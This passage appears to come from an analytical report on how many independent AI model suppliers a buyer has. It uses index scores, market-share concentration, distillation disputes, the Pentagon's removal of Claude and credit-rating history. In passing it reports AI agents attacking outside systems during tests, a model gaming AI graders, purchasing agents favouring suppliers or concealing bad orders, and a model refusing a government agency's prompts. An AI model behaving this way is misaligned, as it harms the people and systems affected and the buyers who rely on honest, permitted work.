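Some of these models may be too weak for the job. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. It introduced version 5 of the index on October 27 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The table compares each developer's best model on that day with its best three weeks later. The scores come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), except the score for Anthropic's new model, which comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

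| Developer | October 27 | November 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 58 | 65 |
| OpenAI | 57 | 62 |
| Google | 50 | 60 |
| Moonshot (China) | 46 | no newer score |

In October, two developers were within five points of the leader and at least four were within 12. By mid-November, three were within five points. Moonshot's October score was 19 points below the new leader's, and every developer outside the top three had scored 50 or less that month. So the same three were the only developers within 12 points unless another had since released a much better model, and Alibaba had released a new model the day before.

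Small changes can alter the count. Google was exactly five points behind, and one of Anthropic's older models moved from 58 to 59 between the two dates. The leader's advantage also depended on an expensive setting. The blogger thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that with Fable 5.2 one setting lower, the top models tie at 62. The lead changes quickly too. According to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*, Anthropic held first place on October 27, Google claimed it on October 28, and Anthropic took it back in November.

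In thezvi's judgment, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but is bad at working out what the user wanted, and aims for whatever an AI grader will rate highly. A manufacturer that ruled out Astra for this reason would have only Anthropic and Google left as top suppliers, unless it tried another OpenAI model.

### How much weakness a buyer can tolerate

Managers have more candidates if they can accept weaker models. At least seven developers had a model that scored 32 or more on version 5 of the index: the four in the table, Meta, DeepSeek and the maker of GLM-5.3.

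Suppose each point on the index saves the manufacturer $500 a year by preventing mistakes, and its current agent runs on the leading model. Moving to Google's best model would cost $2,500 a year in extra mistakes, and moving to Moonshot's would cost $9,500. If the switch itself costs $5,000, the Google agent would have to reduce the cost of the favouritism by more than $7,500 to pay for itself in the first year, and the Moonshot agent by more than $14,500.

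The earlier formula for the best of several candidates gives an estimate of what a longer list is worth, assuming that tests are free and accurate, the incumbent is average, and losses have a standard deviation of $10,000 a year.

| Rivals to choose from | Expected yearly gain, correlation 0.6 | Expected yearly gain, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $3,600 | $1,800 |
| 3 | $5,400 | $2,700 |
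| 6 | $8,000 | $4,000 |

A customer of one of the three leading developers has two rivals to choose from. At a correlation of 0.6, the expected gain from switching is less than the $5,000 it costs. A third rival would raise the gain to just above $5,000, provided its model was no worse at the rest of the work. At a correlation of 0.9, the gain would be less than the cost even with six rivals.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, a firm that needs only what the leading models could do last summer can already run an open-weight model itself. A firm whose needs stay fixed has more models to choose from over time, but one that always insists on the best is limited to the two or three leading developers.

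The lag may be longer than Epoch estimates. On the previous version of Artificial Analysis's index, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader, but on version 5 it was 12 points behind. The 12-point gap depends on Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters Moonshot had not yet published. The best models that anyone could download scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader. Tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't easily train for, make up 60% of version 5's weight. That may explain part of the change, although Artificial Analysis also replaced several tests with harder ones.

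A firm that runs its agent at a low effort setting to save money may be getting weaker performance than it realizes. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest effort setting, which cost about $10 per test task, and 35 at its lowest, which cost about $1. The lower score is only three points above that of the best downloadable models.

The count also depends on the task. Five developers had models that led at least one of the nine tests in October. Google was eight points behind overall but led a test of automating office work, and Meta led a test of reading documents. Artificial Analysis warns that its index may not apply directly to every use. The managers would do better to count the developers whose models can handle their own orders.

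Users' votes give a longer list of frontier suppliers than the tests do. Arena, a website where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, ranks models by their choices. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from a Chinese technology site, gives the scores for the last full week of November. Google led with 1527, followed by Meta on 1512, Anthropic on 1507, Moonshot on 1488 and Alibaba on 1484. Under the usual formula for such scores, people would prefer Google's answer to Alibaba's only about 56% of the time. No OpenAI model was in the top ten. The votes are a weaker guide than the tests for a firm hiring a purchasing agent, because an answer that pleases a reader may still recommend an overpriced supplier.

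### Counting by market share

Economists usually measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which owes half its name to the Albert Hirschman who wrote about exit and voice. It is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' market shares:

*HHI = share₁² + share₂² + share₃² + …*

The effective number of suppliers is one divided by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). If four suppliers each have a quarter of the market, the HHI is 0.25 and the effective number is 4. If one of the four had 85% and the others 5% each, the HHI would be 0.73 and the effective number about 1.4.

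Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated companies' spending on access to language models in late 2025. It put Anthropic's share at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%. These shares contribute 0.277 to the HHI. The remaining 12% adds almost nothing if it is split among many small developers, and 0.014 if it belongs to a single developer. The effective number of suppliers is therefore between 3.4 and 3.6. American competition authorities multiply the index by 10,000 and call a market highly concentrated if the result is above 1,800. The result for this market is about 2,800.

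These shares are estimates by an investor with a financial stake, and they are a year old in a market where the best model can change within a day. They leave out consumers, as well as firms that run open-weight models themselves. Still, counting suppliers by market share gives about the same number as counting them by capability.

The HHI treats every supplier as independent. If their faults are correlated, the earlier division of each loss into a shared and an individual part gives a corrected figure:

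*effective number of independent suppliers = 1 / (r + (1 − r) × HHI)*

Here *r* is the correlation between candidates. When customers use different suppliers, losses specific to each supplier partly cancel out across the economy, but shared losses do not. With an HHI of 0.277, the effective number of suppliers is 3.6 at *r* = 0, 1.4 at *r* = 0.6 and 1.08 at *r* = 0.9. Adding suppliers would hardly help, because at *r* = 0.6 the effective number can never exceed 1.67. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has yet measured the correlation of purchasing agents' losses.

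Market shares matter more for the economy than for one buyer. If every large buyer's agent favours the same marketplace, as Hadfield and Koh fear, how much prices are distorted depends on developers' market shares. The manufacturer can switch to a developer with 1% of the market as easily as to one with 40%, as long as the model is good enough and the developer stays in business.

### Developers that learn from one another's models

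Competing developers may still have trained their models on each other's output, a practice called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, including about 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, the exchanges targeted Claude's skills in reasoning, coding and using tools, which a purchasing agent also uses.

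The numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with all three companies. DeepSeek had answered a similar suspicion about OpenAI's models in a 2025 *Nature* paper on its R1 model. It said that it had not deliberately trained the underlying base model on other models' output, but that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. If so, developers can train on a competitor's output unintentionally.

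American developers have used distillation too. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* states that Elon Musk admitted under oath that his company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The Forbes article that OpenAI links to describes the violation as distilling OpenAI's data to train models.

Distillation may have given these models the same dispositions, but this has not been established. Traits pass through unrelated training data much less reliably when two models have different base models. But a developer that trains on a competitor's full answers to practical questions gives its model direct examples of how the competitor's model sets priorities, so more traits may pass on. Anthropic argued that models distilled in this way were unlikely to keep its safeguards. If so, Claude's skills would spread more readily than its restraint, and a manufacturer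 that switched from Claude to a distilled model could get similar work but more misconduct.

Moonshot was the fourth developer within 12 points of the leader in October. If Anthropic's accusation is right, Moonshot's models may derive partly from Claude, which would make Moonshot a less independent alternative for Anthropic's customers.

### Common data and common owners

All large developers train on text from the web, and many have used Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. It made up 60% of the training mix for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. There is better evidence that shared data makes models alike, such as Bommasani and colleagues' results, than there is about distillation. But nobody has shown that web data gives models a shared tendency to conceal bad orders.

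Developers also pay contractors to write sample answers and rate models' output. Surge AI, one of the largest, has worked for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If the same people rate several developers' models by similar standards, the models could learn similar habits, but this is only a suspicion. The developers write their own instructions for the raters, and those instructions may matter more than who the raters are. These ties can also end suddenly, as when Google and OpenAI moved to stop working with Scale AI, another large contractor, after Meta bought almost half of it in 2025.

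Ownership also links the developers. In January 2025, the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received rights to a share of the developers' revenue and some rights to be consulted or to exercise control. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The FTC's staff warned that the partnerships could give the investors sensitive information about the developers' work and make it harder for the developers to change cloud providers.

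Investment ties can weaken the pressure that customers put on a developer. Google, which has a stake in Anthropic, gains a customer if the manufacturer replaces Claude with Gemini, and it still earns something if the manufacturer switches from Gemini to Claude through Google's cloud service. Nothing in the FTC's findings suggests that an investor's money gives a model particular dispositions, and Google's stake has not made Claude a version of Gemini.

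A developer may depend on a competitor even if neither owns the other. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX, which now owns xAI, $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres. If the report is right, a customer who buys Claude to avoid relying on Musk's companies still relies on them for part of the service.

### When the supplier dismisses the customer

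A supplier on the list may refuse to sell to a particular customer. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a popular programming tool that offers models from several developers. SpaceX had just bought Cursor for $60 billion. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, and cited earlier violations by Musk's companies. Its contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. It proposed to end access on November 12, the longest notice the contract provided for, and to supply no new models in the meantime.

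The developers who used the tool stood to lose OpenAI's models in 76 days because of who had bought the company that made it, though neither the tool's quality nor their conduct had changed. A manufacturer that used a software firm's purchasing tool would face the same risk, and might not learn about such a clause until its supplier invoked it.

OpenAI didn't carry out the threat. It extended access on November 12 without setting a new deadline, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the tool Grok Build. According to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, a Reuters report in The Standard, the tool will offer OpenAI's latest models with stronger protections on how the models and their output are used. Neither company disclosed the price.

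OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. According to Clubic, TechCrunch suggested that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public, and that SpaceX wanted to protect a product it had paid so much for and perhaps to gain OpenAI as a data-centre customer. If the guess about OpenAI is right, a large customer's revenue was enough to make a developer reconsider.

A developer can also narrow a buyer's choice without ending a contract. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2 mainly to organizations that pass its checks, and OpenAI limits its most capable security model to approved customers. Anthropic's promise to keep Fable 5.2 available runs only until November 2027. The managers have reason to count the suppliers that would still serve them if one withdrew. A customer of one of the three leading developers has two alternatives. If one of those refuses to sell, only one replacement is left to test,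 and testing it brings no gain on average, even before the cost of switching.

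## What happened when the Pentagon dismissed Claude

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, ordered its staff and contractors to stop using Anthropic's Claude. No other dismissal of an AI supplier has left such a detailed public record. The Pentagon had more money, more willing suppliers and stronger legal powers than any manufacturer, so its experience shows how dismissal works under favourable conditions.

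### The dispute over two uses

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes most of the background as undisputed. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person's decision.

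In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on its use of Claude and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude could not yet run weapons reliably, and that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible.

The Pentagon replied that the military, not a vendor, decides how to use its tools within the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied seeking any role in operational decisions. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argued that a company may decline the government's business but cannot embed itself in military systems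 "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The second threat suggests that the other vendors were not yet full substitutes. Amodei, who had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, refused.

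### The order and its dates

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose military systems to sabotage or spying. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

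Sources give several dates for the designation because it took several steps. *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes a court order that dates it to March 3, and *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports the public announcement two days later.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
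| February 27 | Trump and Hegseth announce the ban on social media |
| March 3 | Hegseth signs the formal determination |
| March 4 | Anthropic receives formal notice |
| March 5 | The Pentagon announces the designation and gives its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products |

The president's six months ended on August 27, and the 180 days ended on September 1.

### The replacements and their terms

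Within hours of the order, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. xAI also reached one for Grok. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated systems that track behavior. OpenAI claimed the contract had more safeguards than any previous agreement for classified AI work, including Anthropic's, because the company kept control of safety through how it deployed its models and had security-cleared staff working with officials.

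The first public version of OpenAI's agreement was weaker. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "human responsibility for the use of force", which is close to existing Pentagon policy and does not ban fully autonomous weapons. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that OpenAI later amended the agreement to add limits on surveillance after a backlash from its staff and the public. Altman admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". By July, OpenAI was listing bans on all three uses as terms of its defense contracts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

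### What the change cost

Michael told a conference that "the workflows are very similar" and that disruption would be minimal, according to Perez, a reporter for MeriTalk. The Pentagon had already installed OpenAI's models and planned to add others. The arms maker Lockheed Martin also expected little impact, because it did not depend on any single vendor's model.

Many of the people who used Claude disagreed. A Reuters report in Military Times describes staff who deliberately delayed the change, some because they were still building automated workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly in the hope of a settlement. An official said staff were now doing some of Claude's searches by hand in Microsoft Excel. Palantir had used Anthropic's coding tool to build parts of its Maven system, which helps the military analyse intelligence and choose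 targets, and would have to rebuild those parts. Joe Saunders, who heads the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model was simple, and that the hard part was everything people had built around Claude. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. A replacement with exactly the same faults wouldn't require people to change what they check for, but it would also give the Pentagon less reason to switch.

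The Pentagon missed its deadlines by about a month. On September 10, Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on Maven had moved months earlier. After an appeals court upheld the designation on September 25, MeriTalk quoted a spokesperson as saying that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

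Michael's own account in November was narrower. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes CNBC asking him whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He said it was not using Claude for "war activities", for supply-chain activities or for the things Anthropic refused to do, but he did not rule out other uses.

The Pentagon removed Claude in much less time than the 12 to 18 months Saunders estimated, but his estimate was for certifying a replacement. An office can stop using Claude before anything else can do the same work, as the staff who went back to Excel did. The official forecast was too optimistic, given the missed deadlines and the rebuilding at Palantir. None of these accounts gives a total cost, so they don't show whether the Pentagon lost more by switching than it gained.

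### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26 but left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation. The Pentagon therefore continued removing Claude while both cases were pending.

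On August 27, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had denied the company a chance to respond first. She struck down the designation under one law, along with the government-wide ban and the order that stopped contractors from dealing with Anthropic. But she noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to choose its AI vendor.

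On September 25, the appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and found the Pentagon's decision reasonable. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Anthropic's petition for a rehearing quotes the majority's view that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

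The rulings conflict on the motive for the ban, but both can stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and defense contract work, while Lin's ruling protects contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

Anthropic asked for the rehearing on October 13, and the government opposed it on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. A victory would make Anthropic eligible again but presumably not oblige the Pentagon to buy from it.

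### What the Pentagon could gain by switching

The Pentagon objected to two restrictions written into Anthropic's contract. It could find these restrictions, and check whether another supplier had them, by reading contract terms rather than running audits or trials. Companies write their own terms of use and can change them, so suppliers can differ on this point even if their models behave alike. In the earlier threshold formula, the correlation between candidates was therefore low for these restrictions, and dismissal could bring in a supplier that suited the Pentagon better.

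OpenAI's terms make it less clear how much the Pentagon gained by switching suppliers. If OpenAI's contract really prohibits the same uses, the Pentagon went to great trouble to replace one set of limits with a similar one. It may have accepted the new limits because of how they were worded. A person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had offered Anthropic some of the language it wanted, but that Anthropic thought the department could still set the limits aside when it considered this necessary. If OpenAI accepted that freedom, the Pentagon got what it had asked for. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal.

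OpenAI may also have more practical control than Anthropic had. Anthropic gave the California court unrebutted evidence that it could not see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it was in place. Its restrictions were only promises in a contract. OpenAI says it controls safety through deployment and has its own staff involved. If the Pentagon mainly feared interference by its supplier, it would have reason to examine the new arrangement at least as closely as the old one.

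Changing the terms does not make a model more capable, either. Amodei has argued that no current frontier system is reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports. If he is right, the replacements are too unreliable as well, and switching to a supplier that permits this use would not fix that. Even if the Pentagon is right about who should make the decision, it would still need to test whether the replacements are reliable enough.

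In a memo of March 2, the Pentagon's Michael warned that Claude was a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that Anthropic could alter it during a war. But the government later conceded, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Only the government's distrust of Anthropic as a company set Claude apart. By the government's own account, then, replacing Claude with another black-box model would not reduce the risks that come from the technology itself.

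The manufacturer's managers are in a different position from the Pentagon. If their vendor's terms forbade them to buy parts for weapons, they could switch to a vendor without that rule. Favouritism is not a contract term, and switching would not fix it if the other models share it. The Pentagon showed that a determined customer can leave, at considerable cost, but its experience does not show that leaving corrects faults that all the candidates have. Vendors can share faults, as when agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside systems during tests that summer.

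### Whether the threat changed anyone's conduct

The Pentagon threatened the developer, Anthropic, because Claude's own attitude to replacement had no bearing on the contract. The legal blog Notice & Comment observes that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. Anthropic would then have lost an agreement worth at most $100 million a year on average. Instead, the ban extended to military contractors, and Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least 20 times the loss from the contract alone.

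Anthropic refused anyway. It said that dropping the restrictions would erode its founding purpose, so it may have valued them more than the money at stake. Refusing also attracted other customers. More than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the first week of March, according to the company. In November it raised $81.3 billion in a record stock-market listing, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports. Anthropic says the dismissal still cost it billions of dollars in business, although no court has assessed that figure.

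The Pentagon seems to have preferred to keep Claude, but on the Pentagon's terms. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael sent Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." When the talks failed, the department carried out its threat even though that meant losing Claude, which gives other suppliers a reason to take its next threat seriously. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. Yet OpenAI, which had seen all this, later published limits on the same two uses. Future threats may also be weaker if Lin's ruling stands, because the government could not use this designation to cut a critic off from contractors' unrelated business.

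### What military-tuned models add

The models that replaced Claude include versions of ChatGPT and Grok tuned for government use. This tuning matters because a model can still refuse requests after its supplier drops a restriction from its terms. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude it was using refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this.

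However, the Pentagon already had Claude Gov, a set of models adapted for national security work, so it did not need a new supplier to get a specially adapted model. Tuning also works best on faults that the owner can see. Users notice a refusal at once and can report it, but a model may misrepresent an intelligence report without giving any sign. In the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, training on one kind of task often left behavior on other tasks unchanged. A military version of a commercial model may therefore refuse less often and still share the original's other faults.

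Users' reported opinions conflict, so they don't settle which models are better. Michael said in September that military users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than either. In March, an IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and complained that Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael was defending his department's decision, and he was talking about newer models than the contractor had used. Another official said he could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems, but he blamed the difference on the Pentagon's platform, which did not let him build agents or connect the model to his inbox.

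Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whichever company made it, because the leading developer changes so often. The department now has several suppliers installed, so dismissing one should be easier next time. But by excluding Anthropic, it gave up one of the three developers that led the capability tests in November.

The government was reluctant to do without Anthropic's most specialized model. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, was "a separate national security moment" that officials were handling across the government. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos in April, a month after Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk.

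## What credit rating agencies show about switching among similar providers

The Pentagon could leave Claude for suppliers with different contract terms. Before 2008, investors in American mortgage securities could also switch credit rating agencies, but the leading agencies gave those securities almost identical grades.

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The top grade is AAA, or "triple-A". Grades from BBB upwards count as investment grade, and lower ones as speculative or "junk". Becker and Milbourn (2011) explain in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that the issuer, the firm that sells the bond, usually pays for the rating, and investors read it free. Agencies charged investors instead until the early 1970s, about when cheap photocopying made it easy for subscribers to share ratings.

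Issuers want high ratings, which lower their borrowing costs, while investors want accurate ratings to help them decide what to buy. An agency that disappoints an issuer may lose a customer, but misleading investors puts only its reputation at risk.

### How three agencies came to dominate

According to Carrier Management (2013), two American rules made some agencies' ratings hard to avoid. In 1936, bank regulators barred banks from buying bonds rated speculative in recognized rating manuals. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a category of "nationally recognized" agencies whose ratings counted under its rules. According to *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010), mergers reduced this group to Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch, and the SEC admitted no newcomer until 2003. An investor who distrusted all three could consult a fourth agency,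 but its ratings did not satisfy regulators. As of 2007, the three had issued 98.8% of ratings.

### The failure of mortgage ratings

In the years before 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and divided these into slices called "tranches". Owners of the senior tranches were paid first, so those tranches could earn a triple-A rating even when many of the loans were risky. Banks then bundled the lower-rated tranches, which were hard to sell, into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), and rating agencies rated much of each CDO triple-A too.

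The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's had rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities triple-A between 2000 and 2007. In early 2010, only six private companies in the United States had that rating. Of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006, 83% were later downgraded. The commission called the agencies "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". A Senate inquiry blamed inaccurate triple-A ratings from both Moody's and S&P, according to HousingWire.

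Switching between Moody's and S&P would hardly have helped investors in collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, examined 2,790 CDOs. Of the money invested in tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated triple-A, 96.3% was in tranches that both rated triple-A. Switching agencies would therefore have given investors reason to reconsider at most 3.7% of that money.

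Checking that both agencies agreed would not have helped either. Investors accepted lower returns on triple-A tranches with two ratings, presumably because they took the second rating as a sign of safety, but these tranches defaulted more often than tranches with one rating. An earlier study of a wider range of securities, *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), however, found that those with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded. Griffin and colleagues note that its data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades.

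### When the issuer chooses the agency

Bolton and colleagues model one way competition can make ratings worse. In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. An agency announces its fee, studies the investment and shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. Otherwise, it can try another agency, a practice known as ratings shopping.

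Even honest agencies can mislead investors in this way. Suppose each agency mistakenly gives the top grade to one bad security in five, and the agencies make their mistakes independently. An issuer that can ask only one agency can get a top grade for 20% of its bad securities. With two agencies, it can get one for 36%, and with three, 49%. If the agencies always made the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 20% however many agencies there were.

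Independent mistakes help whoever does the choosing. An investor who could see both ratings, and bought only when both agencies gave the top grade, would accept 4% of the bad securities instead of 36%. The manufacturer also benefits from variety, because it sees both agents' answers when it runs them on the same orders.

The agencies in the model may also inflate their ratings deliberately. An agency that does so earns a fee now but loses future business if the investment fails. Some investors allow for this temptation, while others take ratings at face value. Bolton and colleagues find that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings in a boom, when more investors are trusting and the risk of exposure is lower, and when an issuer brings them a lot of business. The influence of large issuers was a real concern, since the SEC had found that 12 banks arranged 80% of the deals in a sample of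 risky mortgage securities.

For many parameter values in the model, two agencies serve the market less well than one, even though two ratings could give investors more information. In a two-period version, where the agencies' reputations depend on their conduct, this holds for all values. The result depends on the investors who take ratings at face value, because a buyer who understood that issuers shop for ratings would discount the rating an issuer selected.

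### What happened when Fitch grew

The rating agency Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in the typical industry in 1997 and about a third in 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn used these differences to test how S&P and Moody's responded to competition.

When Fitch's share of an industry's ratings was 14 percentage points higher, S&P's and Moody's ratings of firms were also higher, by the equivalent of raising about one firm in five by one step, such as from A− to A. In a stricter comparison that followed the same firms over time, the increase was equivalent to raising about one firm in nine by one step. As Fitch's share grew, ratings also became less closely related to the returns investors demanded on the bonds.

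The ratings also became worse at predicting default as Fitch's share grew. In one of Becker and Milbourn's estimates, where Fitch's share was low, firms that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated investment grade. Where Fitch's share was high, the ratio was only 2.2, compared with the 1 expected if the ratings had not predicted default at all.

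Ratings shopping probably does not explain these results. S&P and Moody's rate almost every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer cannot suppress a bad rating. Becker and Milbourn think competition weakened the agencies' reason to protect their reputations, because a strong rival reduces the future profits that a good reputation brings. Those profits play the same role as the extra pay that deters shirking in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model of the labour market.

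Fitch might instead have grown fastest where defaults were hardest to predict. Becker and Milbourn checked this by predicting defaults from firms' accounts, and the predictions were no less accurate where Fitch was strong. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's share and inflated ratings after allowing for unobserved features of the industries. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* supports the original finding in part. It reports that S&P's and Moody's ratings of governments rose after Fitch gained market share, but fell after a smaller agency, DBRS, gained share.

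Competition has improved some other financial forecasts and ratings. Becker and Milbourn cite a study that found benefits from competition among equity analysts, whose forecasts investors can check within months and who are paid indirectly by those investors. Another study they cite found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P began to compete with the established agency. The damage in corporate bonds, if it was real, therefore depended on who paid for the ratings and how soon mistakes came to light.

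### How different opinions became identical ratings

Moody's and S&P privately disagreed about CDOs. Griffin and colleagues obtained the assumptions each agency fed into its model for 716 of them. On the same CDO, the agencies' estimates of how likely the underlying debts were to default differed by 30.3% on average, and their estimates of how correlated those defaults would be differed by 57.2%. When Griffin and colleagues ran both sets of assumptions through a single model, the resulting triple-A portions differed in size by 10.5%.

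The agencies then made adjustments that went beyond their models' results. When Moody's approach justified a triple-A portion 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P raised its own triple-A portion by about 7%. In the opposite case, Moody's raised its portion by about 3.5%. Griffin and colleagues use the term "catering" for an agency relaxing its standards to match a more lenient competitor.

Larger upward adjustments predicted more downgrades. If the agencies had sound reasons for the adjustments, such as information that their models did not use, the adjusted CDOs should have done well. The agency that had originally thought a CDO riskier also tended to downgrade it further, so the private disagreement contained useful information that investors could not see in two identical grades. Griffin and colleagues caution that their statistics only approximate how the agencies influenced each other.

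Gary Witt, a former Moody's manager, told the crisis commission that the banks arranging the deals were quite willing to threaten to drop an agency to get their way. Eric Kolchinsky, another former Moody's manager, told the commission that after he refused one particularly questionable deal, the banker hired another agency and got the two triple-A ratings he wanted.

The threat of dismissal was credible and effective in this market, because a bank could switch to another agency with little loss and the agency it dismissed would lose a fee. The agencies responded by serving banks better, which harmed investors, who had no power to dismiss them.

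### Why an official may prefer the vendor everyone uses

The person who chooses a provider may also have interests that differ from the organization's. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers who care about their reputation for good judgment. Two managers decide in turn whether to make similar investments. Good managers receive useful information and poor ones receive equally convincing noise, but nobody knows which kind a manager is, not even the manager. Employers judge each manager by how the investment turns out and by whether the other manager made the same choice.

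The other manager's choice matters because poor managers agree only by chance, while good managers look at the same facts and so tend to reach the same view. This is true even when unforeseeable events prove that view wrong.

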